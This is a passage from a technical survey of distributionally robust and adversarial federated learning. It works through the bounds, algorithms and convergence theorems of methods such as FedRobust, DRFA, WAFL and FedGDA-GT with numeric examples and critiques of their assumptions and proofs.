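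Deep networks probably violate several of the assumptions. For example, a network with two weights, one after the other, can have the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². At w₁ = w₂ = 0 the gradient is zero but the loss is 1, so the PL condition fails. The gradient also changes faster as the weights grow, so the loss isn't smooth unless the weights are bounded. Networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones, have gradients that jump.

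The bound on the differences between clients can fail even for convex losses. In the earlier example of client drift, the losses w²/2 and 3(w − 1)²/2 have gradients w and 3(w − 1), and the difference between these gradients grows without limit as w grows.

The PL condition is more plausible for the transformations. If γ is large enough, the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss and makes the inner problem strongly concave, which implies the PL condition. But a large γ also keeps the transformations small, so a trainer may have to give up some robustness to make the theorem apply.

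### The bound for new inputs

Reisizadeh and colleagues also bound the error on new inputs from the same clients. They use PAC-Bayes analysis, which derives such bounds from how little a network's outputs change when random noise is added to its weights. They count a training input as an error unless the probability of the correct class exceeds that of every other class by more than a margin θ. The bound limits how much the error rate on new inputs can exceed this training error rate when every client's data undergoes its worst affine transformation.

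Suppose the network has K layers of h neurons with weight matrices W₁, …, W_K, and no input is longer than B. Let ‖W‖σ be the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. Without constants and logarithms, the main term of the bound is

$$\frac{BK\sqrt{h}}{\theta\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{|\gamma-(1+B)G|}\cdot\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|_\sigma\cdot\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|_\sigma^2},\qquad G=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\|W_j\|_\sigma$$

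The bound requires smooth activations, a lower and an upper limit on the geometric mean of the spectral norms, and G below γ. The last requirement is restrictive, because G is 2,046 for ten layers that each have a spectral norm of 2, and the largest γ in the experiments was 50. ReLU isn't smooth, so the bound doesn't cover ReLU networks, although Reisizadeh and colleagues report that they generalise satisfactorily.

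The bound is also far too large to use as a guarantee. With ten layers of 100 neurons, all spectral norms equal to 1, inputs of length 10, a margin of 1 and 5,000 examples per client, the main term is at least 141, even if γ is very large and the missing constant is 1. An error rate cannot exceed 1. Adding clients does not help, because the term shrinks only with the number of examples per client. The practical lesson from the bound is that small spectral norms should help generalisation.

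### A small training loss proves little about other shifts

Reisizadeh and colleagues connect FLRA to distributionally robust optimisation through the cost of transporting a client's inputs. Let moving an input by a distance r cost r²/2. Moving every x to Λx + δ is one way to turn the old distribution into the new one, so the cheapest way costs no more. Write P for the client's distribution of inputs and P′ for the transformed one, and let s be the largest average squared length of the inputs along any one direction, or 1 if that is smaller. Then

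$$W_c(P,P')\;\le\;s\,\big(\|\Lambda-I\|_F^2+\|\delta\|_2^2\big)$$

where W_c is the transport cost. The FLRA penalty is therefore at least γ/s times the transport cost. Subtracting a larger penalty leaves a smaller value, so Φ(w) is at most the value of the problem that charges the adversary γ/s times the transport cost. An adversary who may also choose non-affine changes can only do more harm. FLRA thus minimises a lower bound on the distributionally robust objective, and a small value of Φ does not prove that the worst-case risk is small.

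Multiplying every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by the same factor gives an upper bound on the transport cost that is between 2 and 6,144 times the true cost, provided s is above 1. The larger figure applies when all the images lie along one direction. FLRA may therefore penalize the adversary far too heavily for a simple change of contrast.

FLRA also doesn't cover a separate perturbation for each input. In the earlier example with the points (0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8), separate ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.25 made the classifier wrong on both. To do the same, a single affine transformation would have to move the two scores, 0.6 and −0.6, in opposite directions by more than 1.2 in total. The shift δ moves both scores equally, so only the matrix Λ can change the difference between them, by at most 1.5 times ‖Λ − I‖_F. The transformation can therefore make the classifier wrong on both points only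 if ‖Λ − I‖_F exceeds 0.8, twice the limit in one of the CIFAR-10 tests.

### Results under affine attack

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Reisizadeh and colleagues gave ten clients 5,000 training images each and trained three kinds of image network. At test time, they searched for the worst affine transformation with 100 steps of projected gradient ascent. FedRobust beat FedAvg and two forms of adversarial training in most tests. Its largest gain over FedAvg across a range of attack strengths was 54%.

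FedRobust also trained four times as fast as federated PGD training, mostly because it took fewer steps. PGD took ten attack steps for each weight update, while FedRobust took two in the experiments, although its algorithm as stated takes one. Counting the weight update itself, PGD took 11 steps and FedRobust took three.

Reisizadeh and colleagues gave each client a random affine distortion, but the clients' data still varied little. A random matrix of the size they used changes an image vector by only about 1% of its norm, compared with up to 40% for an adversarial matrix within the limit of 0.4. The tests therefore show that FedRobust helps against a strong affine attack after training on nearly IID clients, but they provide little evidence about clients with different mixes of classes.

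### Raising the weight of the worst client

An affine transformation cannot represent a change in who uses the model. Agnostic federated learning covers such changes by minimising the loss on the worst mixture of clients, which equals the highest loss of any single client. Mohri and colleagues show that this can lead to a different model from standard federated learning, even with unlimited data. This can happen, for example, when every input is the same, one client always labels it A, and another labels it A half the time and B otherwise.

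| Objective | Probability of label A | Loss, client 1 | Loss, client 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.837 |
| Worst mixture | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The agnostic model lowers the second client's loss by 0.144 but raises the first client's by 0.405. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the model is for.

To train such a model, the algorithm takes a descent step on the model's weights and an ascent step on the clients' shares λᵢ of the mixture. The ascent step adds a multiple of each client's loss to its share, then moves to the nearest set of shares that are non-negative and sum to 1. With equal shares, losses of 0.2 and 0.8 and a step size of 0.5, the shares first become 0.6 and 0.9, then 0.35 and 0.65 after the correction. If the losses never changed, the second client's share would reach 1 after four steps. In practice, its loss falls as its share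 grows, and the shares can settle. In the earlier example with losses w² and (w − 1)² + 0.5, small steps lead to a 75% share for the second client, which equalises the two losses.

For convex losses with bounded gradients, Mohri and colleagues prove that the expected worst-mixture loss of the averaged weights approaches the minimum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Halving the error takes four times as many steps, and each step requires communication.

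They also bound the difference between the true and the training loss for every mixture. Part of this bound is proportional to √(Σλᵢ²/Nᵢ), where λᵢ is the weight on client i and Nᵢ is its number of examples. Suppose one client has 10,000 examples and another has 100. Putting all the weight on the small client makes this part about ten times as large as weighting the clients in proportion to their data. Phones often hold only a few hundred examples, so *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) pools clients into groups and guards the worst group. This tightens the bounds but doesn't protect individual clients within a group.

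Mohri and colleagues found modest gains in their experiments. On census data, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, treating people with a doctorate as one client and everyone else as another.

| Training | Accuracy, 413 people with a doctorate | Accuracy, 32,148 others |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 69.61% | 82.24% |
| Worst mixture | 71.53% | 80.20% |
| Doctorate data only | 73.58% | 53.12% |

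In a language-modelling test with documents and conversations, performance on the better domain dropped more. Perplexity (lower is better) fell from 96.98 to 86.33 on documents, the worse domain, but rose from 62.50 to 78.48 on conversations.

### Doing it with fewer rounds

*Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* (Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi, 2021) introduces DRFA, an algorithm in which clients take τ local steps between communications.

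1. The server draws clients with probabilities equal to their current shares, and picks one of the coming τ steps at random.
2. The chosen clients train for τ steps. They return their final weights and their weights at the randomly picked step, called the snapshot.
3. The server averages each of the two sets of weights. The average of the final weights becomes the new shared model.
4. The server sends the averaged snapshot to a second group of clients, drawn uniformly, and they return their losses on it.
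5. The server raises the shares of these clients in proportion to τ times their losses and corrects the shares as before.

The snapshot represents all the models the clients passed through during the round. The resulting update is correct on average, but its variance grows with τ², so very long rounds make the shares erratic.

For convex losses, the error after T training steps falls as T^(−3/8), with about T^(3/4) rounds of communication. Ignoring constants, 10,000 steps would take 1,000 rounds and leave an error of 0.032, whereas the original algorithm would take 10,000 rounds and leave an error of 0.01. For nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks, the theorem bounds the squared gradient of a smoothed worst-client loss, and this bound falls as T^(−1/8). Halving it would take 256 times as many steps.

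In one test, Deng and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Fashion-MNIST with ten clients, each of which had data from a single class. DRFA reached 50% accuracy on the worst client in fewer rounds than the original agnostic algorithm. FedAvg had about the same average accuracy as DRFA but still hadn't reached 50% on the worst client after 300 rounds.

Neither algorithm used adversarial examples in these tests. A trainer who wants both kinds of protection can have clients report robust losses instead of standard ones. For a linear model, the worst-case risk is still convex, so the convergence theorem of Mohri and colleagues should still hold if clients solve the inner maximisation exactly. In a deep network, gradient masking could make a client's robust loss look lower than it is, and the client would then get too little weight.

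### Wasserstein balls and a bound in the useful direction

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Wasserstein Robust Federated Learning*, draw a single Wasserstein ball around the pooled training data. Their method, WAFL, also replaces the limit with a penalty, but here the penalty yields an upper bound. Write z for an example (x, y), P̂ for the pooled training data and d for the distance between examples. For every γ ≥ 0,

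$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim Q}\big[L(w;z')\big]\;\le\;\gamma\varepsilon^2+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\hat P}\Big[\max_{z'}\big\{L(w;z')-\gamma d^2(z',z)\big\}\Big]$$

Under mild conditions, this becomes an equality at the best γ. If the right-hand side is small, the risk is small for every distribution in the ball, a guarantee that FLRA's objective cannot provide. Each example also gets its own perturbation.

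The earlier shift example shows how the choice of γ affects the bound. Suppose (0.4, 0.2) is the only training input and labels cannot change. With γ = 5, the maximum in braces is 0.473. At a radius of 0.09, the bound is 0.513, which equals the true worst loss. At a radius of 0.2, the bound is 0.673, while the true worst loss is 0.620.

Each client trains as in FedAvg, but on perturbed examples that it finds by gradient ascent on the penalised loss. If γ exceeds the smoothness constant of the loss with respect to the input, this problem is strongly concave and gradient ascent finds the one maximum. This removes the main uncertainty of PGD, but a large γ can make the bound very loose. If a deep network needs γ = 1,000, a radius of only 0.1 adds 10 to the bound, over four times the loss from random guessing among ten classes. With a smaller γ the inequality still holds, but the client can no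 longer be sure that it has found the maximum.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a large enough ball contains every mixture of the clients. It also contains many distributions that no one expects to meet, and training against them can cost accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, avoid this by giving each client its own ball and letting the adversary choose the mixture as well. The trainer then minimises the largest robust loss of any client:

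$$\min_w\max_{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\max_{Q_i:\,W_p(Q_i,\hat P_i)\le\varepsilon_i}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_i}\big[L(w;z)\big]$$

Here P̂ᵢ is client i's training data. A client with few examples can have a larger radius εᵢ, because its data may represent its true distribution poorly. If every client's true distribution lies in its ball, this objective is an upper bound on the true risk under any mixture. With ten clients, if each ball has a 1% chance of not containing its client's true distribution, the bound holds with probability at least 90%.

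This guarantee requires too much data to be realistic for images. Under the standard result that Liu and colleagues cite, halving the radius at the same confidence takes 16 times as many examples when each example consists of four numbers, and 2³⁰⁷² times as many when each is a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers. Liu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated market with six clients and only a few input variables, where such a guarantee is more plausible.

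BiDRO-FedAvg combines DRFA's sampling and snapshots with WAFL's penalised perturbations. For convex losses it converges at the same rate as DRFA, T^(−3/8), apart from the error in solving the inner maximisation. But its analysis allows only three local steps per round when T is 10,000, so training takes over 3,300 rounds.

The algorithm minimises the penalised loss, but the guarantee applies to the problem with fixed radii. Liu and colleagues prove that each penalised solution is also the worst case in some Wasserstein ball, but the ball's radius depends on the model. In the linear example, the radius doubled when the weights doubled. A trainer can get a bound for the chosen radii by adding γᵢεᵢᵖ to each client i's penalised loss, where γᵢ is that client's penalty, and taking the largest sum across clients.

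### Clients that took no part in training

The methods make different promises about a client that joins after training.

| Method | When the guarantee covers a new client |
|---|---|
| FLRA | No theorem covers one; the bound is for new inputs from the training clients |
| Agnostic learning and DRFA | Its distribution is a mixture of the training clients' distributions |
| WAFL | Its distribution is within the radius ε of the pooled training data |
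| BiDRO-FedAvg | Its distribution is a mixture of distributions from the clients' balls |

Mohri and colleagues extend their bound to distributions that are not mixtures by adding the largest possible loss times the ℓ₁ distance from the new distribution to the nearest mixture. This distance does not depend on how similar two images look. If a new camera makes every pixel slightly brighter, so that none of its images could have come from a training client, the distance is 2 and the bound is useless. A Wasserstein distance would be small here, so it suits new cameras better. Mixtures are better suited to changes in who uses the model.

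For WAFL, Nguyen and colleagues propose changing the clients' weights to move the centre of the ball towards a known target. This requires some data from the target, which a trainer may not have.

*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Sani and Farnia, 2024) certifies how a finished model will perform on new clients, regardless of how it was trained. The paper assumes that the tested and new clients are drawn independently from one population of clients. The server needs only each tested client's average loss.

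Suppose 100 clients with 500 examples each report their error rates. With 95% confidence, the share of the population with a true error rate of at least 30% is at most the share of tested clients with a measured rate of at least 21.3%, plus 20.4 percentage points. If five of the 100 clients measure 21.3% or higher, at most 25.4% of the population has a true error rate of 30% or more. The added term falls to 7.3 points with 1,000 clients but rises to 55 points with ten, which is too large to be useful. The theorem assumes the model is fixed in advance, so the tested clients should not be ones that trained it.

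The theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so clients can also report their error rates under a stated attack. The certificate then covers that attack on new clients, but not a stronger one.

Najafi and colleagues also consider new clients from a different population, for example when a developer tests an app on users in Hong Kong and releases it in New York. The developer must assume a limit on how much the two populations differ. The certificate depends on that limit, which the developer can't check with tests in Hong Kong.

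## Checking whether training reaches a low worst-case loss

A trained model can only be robust if its training loss on perturbed inputs is low, and federated adversarial training does not always achieve this. In Zizzo and colleagues' experiments on handwriting, training never converged when half of the inputs were adversarial from the start. Clients can measure the loss on perturbed inputs as they train, so they can check whether a finished run succeeded without a theorem. A convergence theorem can establish in advance which network sizes, learning rates and numbers of rounds are enough to reach a low loss, even when clients take several local steps on different data.

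### A theorem for very wide networks

Li, Song and Yang (2022) prove a theorem of this kind in *Federated Adversarial Learning*, which they believe is the first theoretical study of the question. The same convergence result appears in the abstract of the ICML 2023 version. The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units. Training changes only the weights into the hidden units, while the biases and output weights keep their random starting values. Each of the m clients has N examples. Every input has length 1, and the adversary can move it by an ℓ₂ distance of at most ε without changing its length.

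The labels are numbers between −1 and 1. The loss must be convex in the prediction, must not change faster than the prediction and label do, and must be zero when the two are equal. The absolute error divided by √2 meets these conditions, but cross-entropy does not, because it stays above zero.

Training follows the usual federated algorithm, with τ local steps per round. Before each step, the client attacks all of its examples afresh using its current local network, then trains on the results. The server multiplies the average change in the weights by its own learning rate.

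Let ξ be the training loss that the trainer wants to reach, d the number of input coordinates, and γ a measure of how far apart the training inputs are. (This γ has nothing to do with the penalty in FLRA.) The theorem involves a number R that is polynomial in (mN/ξ)^(1/γ), and it has these conditions:

- The width h is at least a polynomial in d and (mN/ξ)^(1/γ).
- The number of rounds T is at least a polynomial in R/ξ.
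- The clients' learning rate is 1/τ, and the server's is 1 divided by a polynomial in mN, R and 1/ξ.

Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider,

$$\min_{t\le T}\;\frac{1}{mN}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_{w_t}(\tilde x_{ij}),y_{ij}\big)\;\le\;\xi$$

Here f with weights w_t is the shared network in round t, and x̃ᵢⱼ is the adversarial example that client i made from its jth input. If the labels are 1 and −1 and the loss is the scaled absolute error, a prediction with the wrong sign has a loss of at least 0.707. A loss of 0.01 would therefore mean the network gets at most 1.4% of these examples wrong. The minimum over t means the bound holds for the best round, which may not be the last.

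### How far apart the inputs must be

Let δ now be the smallest distance between any two training inputs. The theorem requires a positive γ that satisfies

$$\gamma\le\delta(\delta-2\varepsilon)$$

This condition arises because the proof uses a perturbed input's inner product with each training input to identify its original. Two vectors of length 1 at distance r have inner product 1 − r²/2. A perturbed input is within ε of its original, so their inner product is at least 1 − ε²/2. It is at least δ − ε from every other training input, so those inner products are at most 1 − (δ − ε)²/2. The difference between the two bounds is δ(δ − 2ε)/2.

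With δ = 0.4 and ε = 0.15, the inner product is at least 0.98875 for the right original and at most 0.96875 for any other, so γ = 0.04 satisfies the condition. At ε = 0.2, both bounds are 0.98, so they no longer separate the inputs and no positive γ satisfies the condition.

The required width rises steeply before that point, because 1/γ is an exponent. The table uses δ = 0.4, ten clients with 100 examples each and a target loss of 0.1, so mN/ξ is 10,000.

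| Radius ε | Largest γ | Exponent 1/γ | (mN/ξ)^(1/γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 8.3 | about 10³³ |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 12.5 | 10⁵⁰ |
| 0.15 | 0.04 | 25 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.20 | none | – | no guarantee |

If the polynomial in the theorem were the first power, the last column would be the number of hidden units. The number of rounds grows similarly. By comparison, in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021), which introduced FedDynAT, adversarial training with five non-IID clients took about 800 rounds to converge, and ordinary FedAvg took 300.

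The condition also doesn't depend on labels, so two nearly identical pictures of the same cat violate it, although a model can easily classify both. Li and colleagues' definition compares only inputs on different clients, but the lemma that uses it requires every pair to be separated, including pairs on the same client. No client can check the condition alone, because it depends on other clients' data.

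Li and colleagues tested how separation affects training on three simulated two-dimensional datasets, made by scaling the same kind of data up or down. They used four clients and a hidden layer of 128 units. Adversarial training needed half the learning rate on the most crowded dataset to avoid diverging, while ordinary FedAvg converged by about round 40 on all three. These datasets almost certainly violate the theorem's condition. Each has 800 training points drawn from bell-shaped clusters, and even the most spread-out one should have about a dozen pairs closer together than twice the radius. The experiment therefore suggests that well-separated data make adversarial training easier, but it does not test the theorem.

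### The proof and a gap in it

The proof compares the shared network with a fixed network that already withstands the attack. To construct the fixed network, Li and colleagues start with a polynomial that is close to 1 when the inner product of a perturbed input and a training input is high enough to indicate that the first came from the second, and close to 0 otherwise. They multiply the polynomial's value for each training input by that input's label and add up the results, which gives a function that fits every perturbed input. For γ = 0.04 and the numbers in the table, the polynomial may need a degree of about 7,850.

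Using lemmas from *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020), which deals with pooled data, they show that a wide enough ReLU network can approximate this function while keeping each hidden unit's weights within R/h^(2/3) of their random starting values. This comparison network has a worst-case loss of at most ξ.

Near the starting weights, the network's output is almost linear in the weights, so the loss is almost convex. If the shared network has a higher loss than the comparison network, a small gradient step brings its weights closer to the comparison network's. The distance between them can't fall below zero, so over many rounds the shared network's average loss can't stay much higher than the comparison network's. The argument works for any sequence of perturbed inputs, so the theorem makes no assumption about the attack or how the clients' data differ.

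When clients take more than one local step, however, their averaged update isn't a gradient step for the shared network. Li and colleagues bound the difference between the two, summed over the h hidden units, by a constant times h^(2/3). This bound hardly restricts the update. The output weights are at most h^(−1/3), so the update and the gradient for each hidden unit are at most that long. Their summed difference therefore couldn't exceed 2h^(2/3) even if the clients moved in exactly the wrong direction.

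To work with such a weak bound, the convergence part of the proof assumes that the comparison network lies within R/h^(3/4) of the starting weights. But the earlier part only shows that it lies within R/h^(2/3), which is 100 times as far at a width of 10²⁴. Increasing R can't close this gap, because the required width grows with R¹², and a greater width increases the ratio between the two distances.

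In fact, no network within the smaller distance can fit the labels. If each of the h units moves by R/h^(3/4), the output changes by at most

$$h\cdot h^{-1/3}\cdot\frac{R}{h^{3/4}}=\frac{R}{h^{1/12}}$$

The proof requires a width of at least about (R/ξ)¹², which makes this change no larger than about ξ. Since the random starting network outputs nearly zero, the comparison network would also predict nearly zero for every input. With labels of 1 and −1, its scaled absolute error would be about 0.7. By the same calculation, the shared network's outputs can change by only about ξ over all of training, given the learning rate and number of rounds that the proof needs.

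The 2022 proof therefore doesn't establish the theorem for clients that take several local steps, the case that distinguishes it from earlier work. If every client takes just one step, the averaged update is exactly the gradient on the pooled adversarial examples. The problematic term is then zero, and the proof for pooled data works. But this is central adversarial training with the computation distributed across clients, and it loses the reduction in communication that FedAvg was designed to provide.

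Li and colleagues concede that the required width, 10²⁴ for a target loss of 0.01, is impractical. They suggest that a refined proof could reduce the exponent from 12 to about 3, and the width to about a million. Both widths leave out R, which is also enormous. The refinement would also widen the gap in the proof by putting the comparison network even closer to the starting weights.

### Which loss the theorem bounds

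Even a complete proof would leave a second problem, because the theorem measures the shared network's loss on adversarial examples that each client made against its own local network. The worst input for a local network may not be the worst for the shared one, so a guarantee for the shared network requires an attack on that network. Ding and colleagues define the risk with an attack on the same network that they evaluate.

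For example, suppose that two clients have linear models with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2), so the averaged model has weights (0.5, 0.5). The input is (0.4, 0.2), its label is +1, and each coordinate can change by up to 0.35. The first client's attack lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, giving (0.05, 0.55). The client's own model misclassifies this input, with a score of −0.45. The averaged model's score is 0.3, the same as on the unaltered input, and its cross-entropy loss is 0.554. The worst input for the averaged model is (0.05, −0.15), where the score is −0.05, the loss is 0.718 and the prediction is wrong.

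Li and colleagues also define a worst-case version of their loss, in which they equate the attack on the local network with the maximum of the shared network's loss. This holds only if the two networks have the same worst inputs. They do when a client takes a single local step, because it attacks the shared weights it has just received. With more steps, the proof doesn't guarantee that the networks stay similar. At a local learning rate of 1/τ, a client's outputs can change within one round by up to h^(1/3), where h is the network's width, or 100 million at a width of 10²⁴.

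According to *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (2022), the mismatch can grow because each client generates adversarial examples against its own biased decision boundary, and training on them reinforces the bias.

The theorem also holds for any attack that stays within the radius, including one that returns every input unchanged. It bounds A(w), the loss on the examples that the clients' search found, but not T(w), the loss at the true worst points for the shared network. The two are equal only when clients take one local step and solve the inner maximisation exactly, and PGD does not guarantee an exact solution.

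A trainer can at least measure the loss of the shared network. Before its first local step, each client can attack the shared weights it has received and report the resulting loss to the server. The average of these losses is a lower bound on T(w) and helps identify the best round. It covers only the training inputs, so it doesn't measure performance on new data. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Federated Adversarial Learning* notes that existing work has concentrated on convergence rather than generalization.

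### Descent and ascent with a shared adversary

Other theorems deal with federated minimax problems in general. One player chooses the weights w to make the average of the clients' losses small, and the other chooses a variable v to make it large:

$$\min_w\max_v\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(w,v)$$

In local gradient descent ascent, each client takes several steps that lower its loss by changing w and raise it by changing v, and the server then averages both variables. Deng and Mahdavi (2021), in *Local Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent*, analysed the version that computes gradients on random batches. They assumed that every client's loss is strongly convex in w and strongly concave in v, meaning that it curves upwards in w and downwards in v by at least a fixed amount. As Sun and Wei restate the result, the squared distance to the solution then falls roughly as 1/T over T rounds, so reducing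 it tenfold takes about ten times as many rounds.

Reaching the correct solution requires step sizes that shrink during training. With a constant step size, the method can settle on the wrong solution, even if clients use exact gradients. In an example from Sun and Wei, two clients' losses depend on a weight w through w² − w and 4w² − 32w, which are smallest at 0.5 and 4. The solution of the joint problem is 3.3. If each client takes ten steps with a step size of 0.1, the averaged weight settles at 2.35. With 50 steps and a step size of 0.001, it settles at 3.22.

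Their algorithm, FedGDA-GT, removes this error by correcting each client's gradient:

1. The server sends w and v to the clients.
2. Each client computes its gradient at that point and sends it to the server, which returns the average of all the gradients.
3. At each local step, the client computes its gradient at its current point, subtracts its own gradient from step 2 and adds the average. It then moves w down and v up along the corrected gradient.
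4. The server averages the clients' results and, if they fall outside the permitted sets, moves them back in.

In the example, the clients' gradients at w = 3.3 are 5.6 and −5.6, which average to zero. The first client's corrected gradient is 5.6 − 5.6 + 0 = 0, and the second's is −5.6 + 5.6 + 0 = 0, so neither client changes w, however many local steps it takes.

Under the same strong convexity and concavity, and with exact gradients, Sun and Wei prove that a suitable constant step size shrinks the squared distance by at least a fixed factor per round. The number of rounds needed to reach an error ξ therefore grows only as log(1/ξ), however much the clients differ. Each round takes two uploads and two downloads, twice as many as FedAvg.

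The theorem doesn't show that local steps reduce communication. Let κ be the smoothness constant of the losses divided by their minimum curvature. At the best step size, the proof's bound on the squared distance is multiplied by about 1 − 1/(4κ²) each round, however many local steps the clients take. With κ = 10, guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in the squared distance takes about 920 rounds. For ordinary descent ascent, with one step per round, the corresponding factor is 1 − 1/κ², and the same reduction takes about 230 rounds. Sun and Wei prove a speed-up from local steps only when all clients have the same loss.

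Their experiments are more encouraging. With 20 dissimilar clients and 20 or 50 local steps, FedGDA-GT needed far fewer rounds than one-step descent ascent and reached a more accurate solution than the local method without correction. But all runs used the same learning rate, and one-step descent ascent might have tolerated a larger one. The two players' variables also didn't interact in this test, so neither player had to respond to the other.

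Adversarial training doesn't satisfy the assumptions of these theorems. A deep network's loss is not convex in the weights, and even a linear model violates the condition that the loss be concave in the perturbation. Its cross-entropy loss is convex in the perturbation, so the worst perturbation lies at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. Sun and Wei's robust regression test, which adds one shift to every input, has the same problem because squared error is convex in the shift. FedGDA-GT did better than the uncorrected method in that test when clients differed strongly, but that result does not follow from its theorem.

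The shared variable v is another obstacle. To give every input its own perturbation, v would have to contain one for each training example on every client. Client i's loss doesn't depend on the other clients' perturbations, so it is flat in those directions and can't be strongly concave in v. The clients would also have to send their perturbations to the server.

### Why small gradients are not enough

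Later theorems do not assume that the loss is convex in the weights. *Federated Minimax Optimization* (Sharma, Panda and colleagues, 2022) analyses local descent ascent for losses that are nonconvex in w and either are concave in v or satisfy the PL condition in v. It proves that the number of examples the method needs is of the best possible order for several classes of problem, and that the work of processing them divides evenly among the clients.

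*Stochastic Smoothed Gradient Descent Ascent for Federated Minimax Optimization* (2023) gives the number of rounds and examples a related method needs to reduce the gradients to a size of about ξ. With m clients, the number of rounds is proportional to κ/ξ², and the number of examples per client is proportional to κ²/(mξ⁴). Halving ξ therefore takes four times as many rounds and 16 times as many examples per client. Doubling the number of clients halves the number of examples per client but doesn't reduce the number of rounds. These rates hold if every client takes part in each round or if the clients don't differ.

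| Result | Main assumptions | What becomes small | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, as stated | Very wide two-layer network, training inputs more than 2ε apart | Loss on the clients' adversarial examples, in the best round | Polynomial in R/ξ |
| Local descent ascent, shrinking steps | Strongly convex in w, strongly concave in v | Squared distance to the solution | About 1/ξ |
| FedGDA-GT | The same, with exact gradients | Squared distance to the solution | About log(1/ξ) |
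| Smoothed descent ascent | Full participation or clients that don't differ | Gradients | About κ/ξ² |

The last row gives a much weaker guarantee. A point where the gradients are zero is called a stationary point, and its worst-case loss can be high. For example, the earlier two-weight network with the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has zero gradients at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where its loss is 1. If an adversary can change the input of 1 by up to 0.1, the worst-case loss at that point is still 1, whereas at w₁ = w₂ = 1 it is only 0.01.

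The adversary can also get stuck at a weak perturbation. In the earlier regression example with errors of 1 and −1, a shared shift of s makes the mean squared error 1 + s². The gradient with respect to s is zero at s = 0, even though that is the adversary's worst choice. So a small gradient with respect to the perturbation doesn't show that the adversary has found a harmful one, unless a condition such as concavity rules out points like this. The theorem for FedRobust that doesn't assume the PL condition for the weights is also a stationary-point result.

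Another weakness is that such theorems often assume the inner maximisation is accurate. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* assumes a bound on the error that PGD causes in the gradient with respect to the weights, and explains that finding almost the highest loss does not guarantee such a bound. The linear classifier with weights (2, −0.001) shows why. For the input (0.4, 0.2) with label +1 and ε = 0.25, the worst perturbation raises the second coordinate to 0.45. If the search lowers that coordinate to −0.05 instead, the loss it finds is less than 0.0005 below the maximum. But the gradient with respect to the second weight is −0.19 at the worst point and 0.02 at the point found, so the update moves that weight in the wrong direction.

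The same paper proposes FedWAvg, in which the server gives more weight to clients whose final layer points in nearly the same direction as the shared model's. The paper proves that, for the same client models, the average difference in direction is never larger with this weighting than with FedAvg. It explicitly does not claim that training converges on the minimax objective, or that a smaller difference makes the model more robust.

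## Checking whether robustness carries over to new data

A model that withstands attacks on its training inputs may still fail when new inputs are attacked. The generalisation gap, R(w) − T(w), is the worst-case risk on new inputs minus the worst-case risk on the training inputs. Tu and colleagues distinguish two main ways to bound such a gap. One uses the whole class of models to derive a bound that holds for any model training might return. The other uses how much the training algorithm's result depends on any single example.

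### Bounds that hold for every model at once

If someone fixes a model before seeing the data, its average loss on the data is a good estimate of its risk. With 50,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1, the true risk exceeds the average by at most √(log 20/100,000), or 0.0055, with 95% probability. This does not apply to a model trained on the same examples, because training fits its weights to them.

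A uniform-convergence bound solves this by holding for all models in the class at once. For a finite class of M models, it replaces log 20 with log(20M). A network with a million 32-bit weights is one of at most 2^(32,000,000) networks, so the bound rises from 0.0055 to about 15, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

Rademacher complexity is a finer measure of the size of a class. It assigns a random sign, +1 or −1, to each training example and measures how well the losses of the best-matching model agree with the signs. A class that can match random signs can also fit accidents of the sample. Sun and Wei use it to bound the risk in federated minimax problems. Let v be the adversary's choice, R(w, v) the true risk and f(w, v) the training risk. If each of m clients has N examples and no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every w satisfies

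$$\max_v R(w,v)\;\le\;\max_v f(w,v)+2\mathcal{R}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(C/\delta)}{2mN}}+2L_v r$$

Here 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity, C is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the adversary's options, and L_v limits how fast the loss changes with v. For losses that take finitely many values, Sun and Wei bound 𝓡 by

$$\mathcal{R}\le M\sqrt{\frac{2d}{mN}\Big(1+\log\frac{mN}{d}\Big)}$$

where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√(mN), as it would for pooled data.

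This bound is still too large for many practical problems. A linear classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups has a VC dimension of 3,073. With 50,000 images, the bound on 2𝓡 is 1.36, which is higher than any possible error rate. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25 million images.

The bound also covers only an adversary who makes one choice v for all inputs, such as a shared shift. If v listed a separate perturbation for every training input, log C would grow in proportion to the number of examples, and the third term would not shrink. When v is each client's share of the test data, Sun and Wei recover the bound that Mohri and colleagues had proved for client mixtures.

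### A bound for separate perturbations

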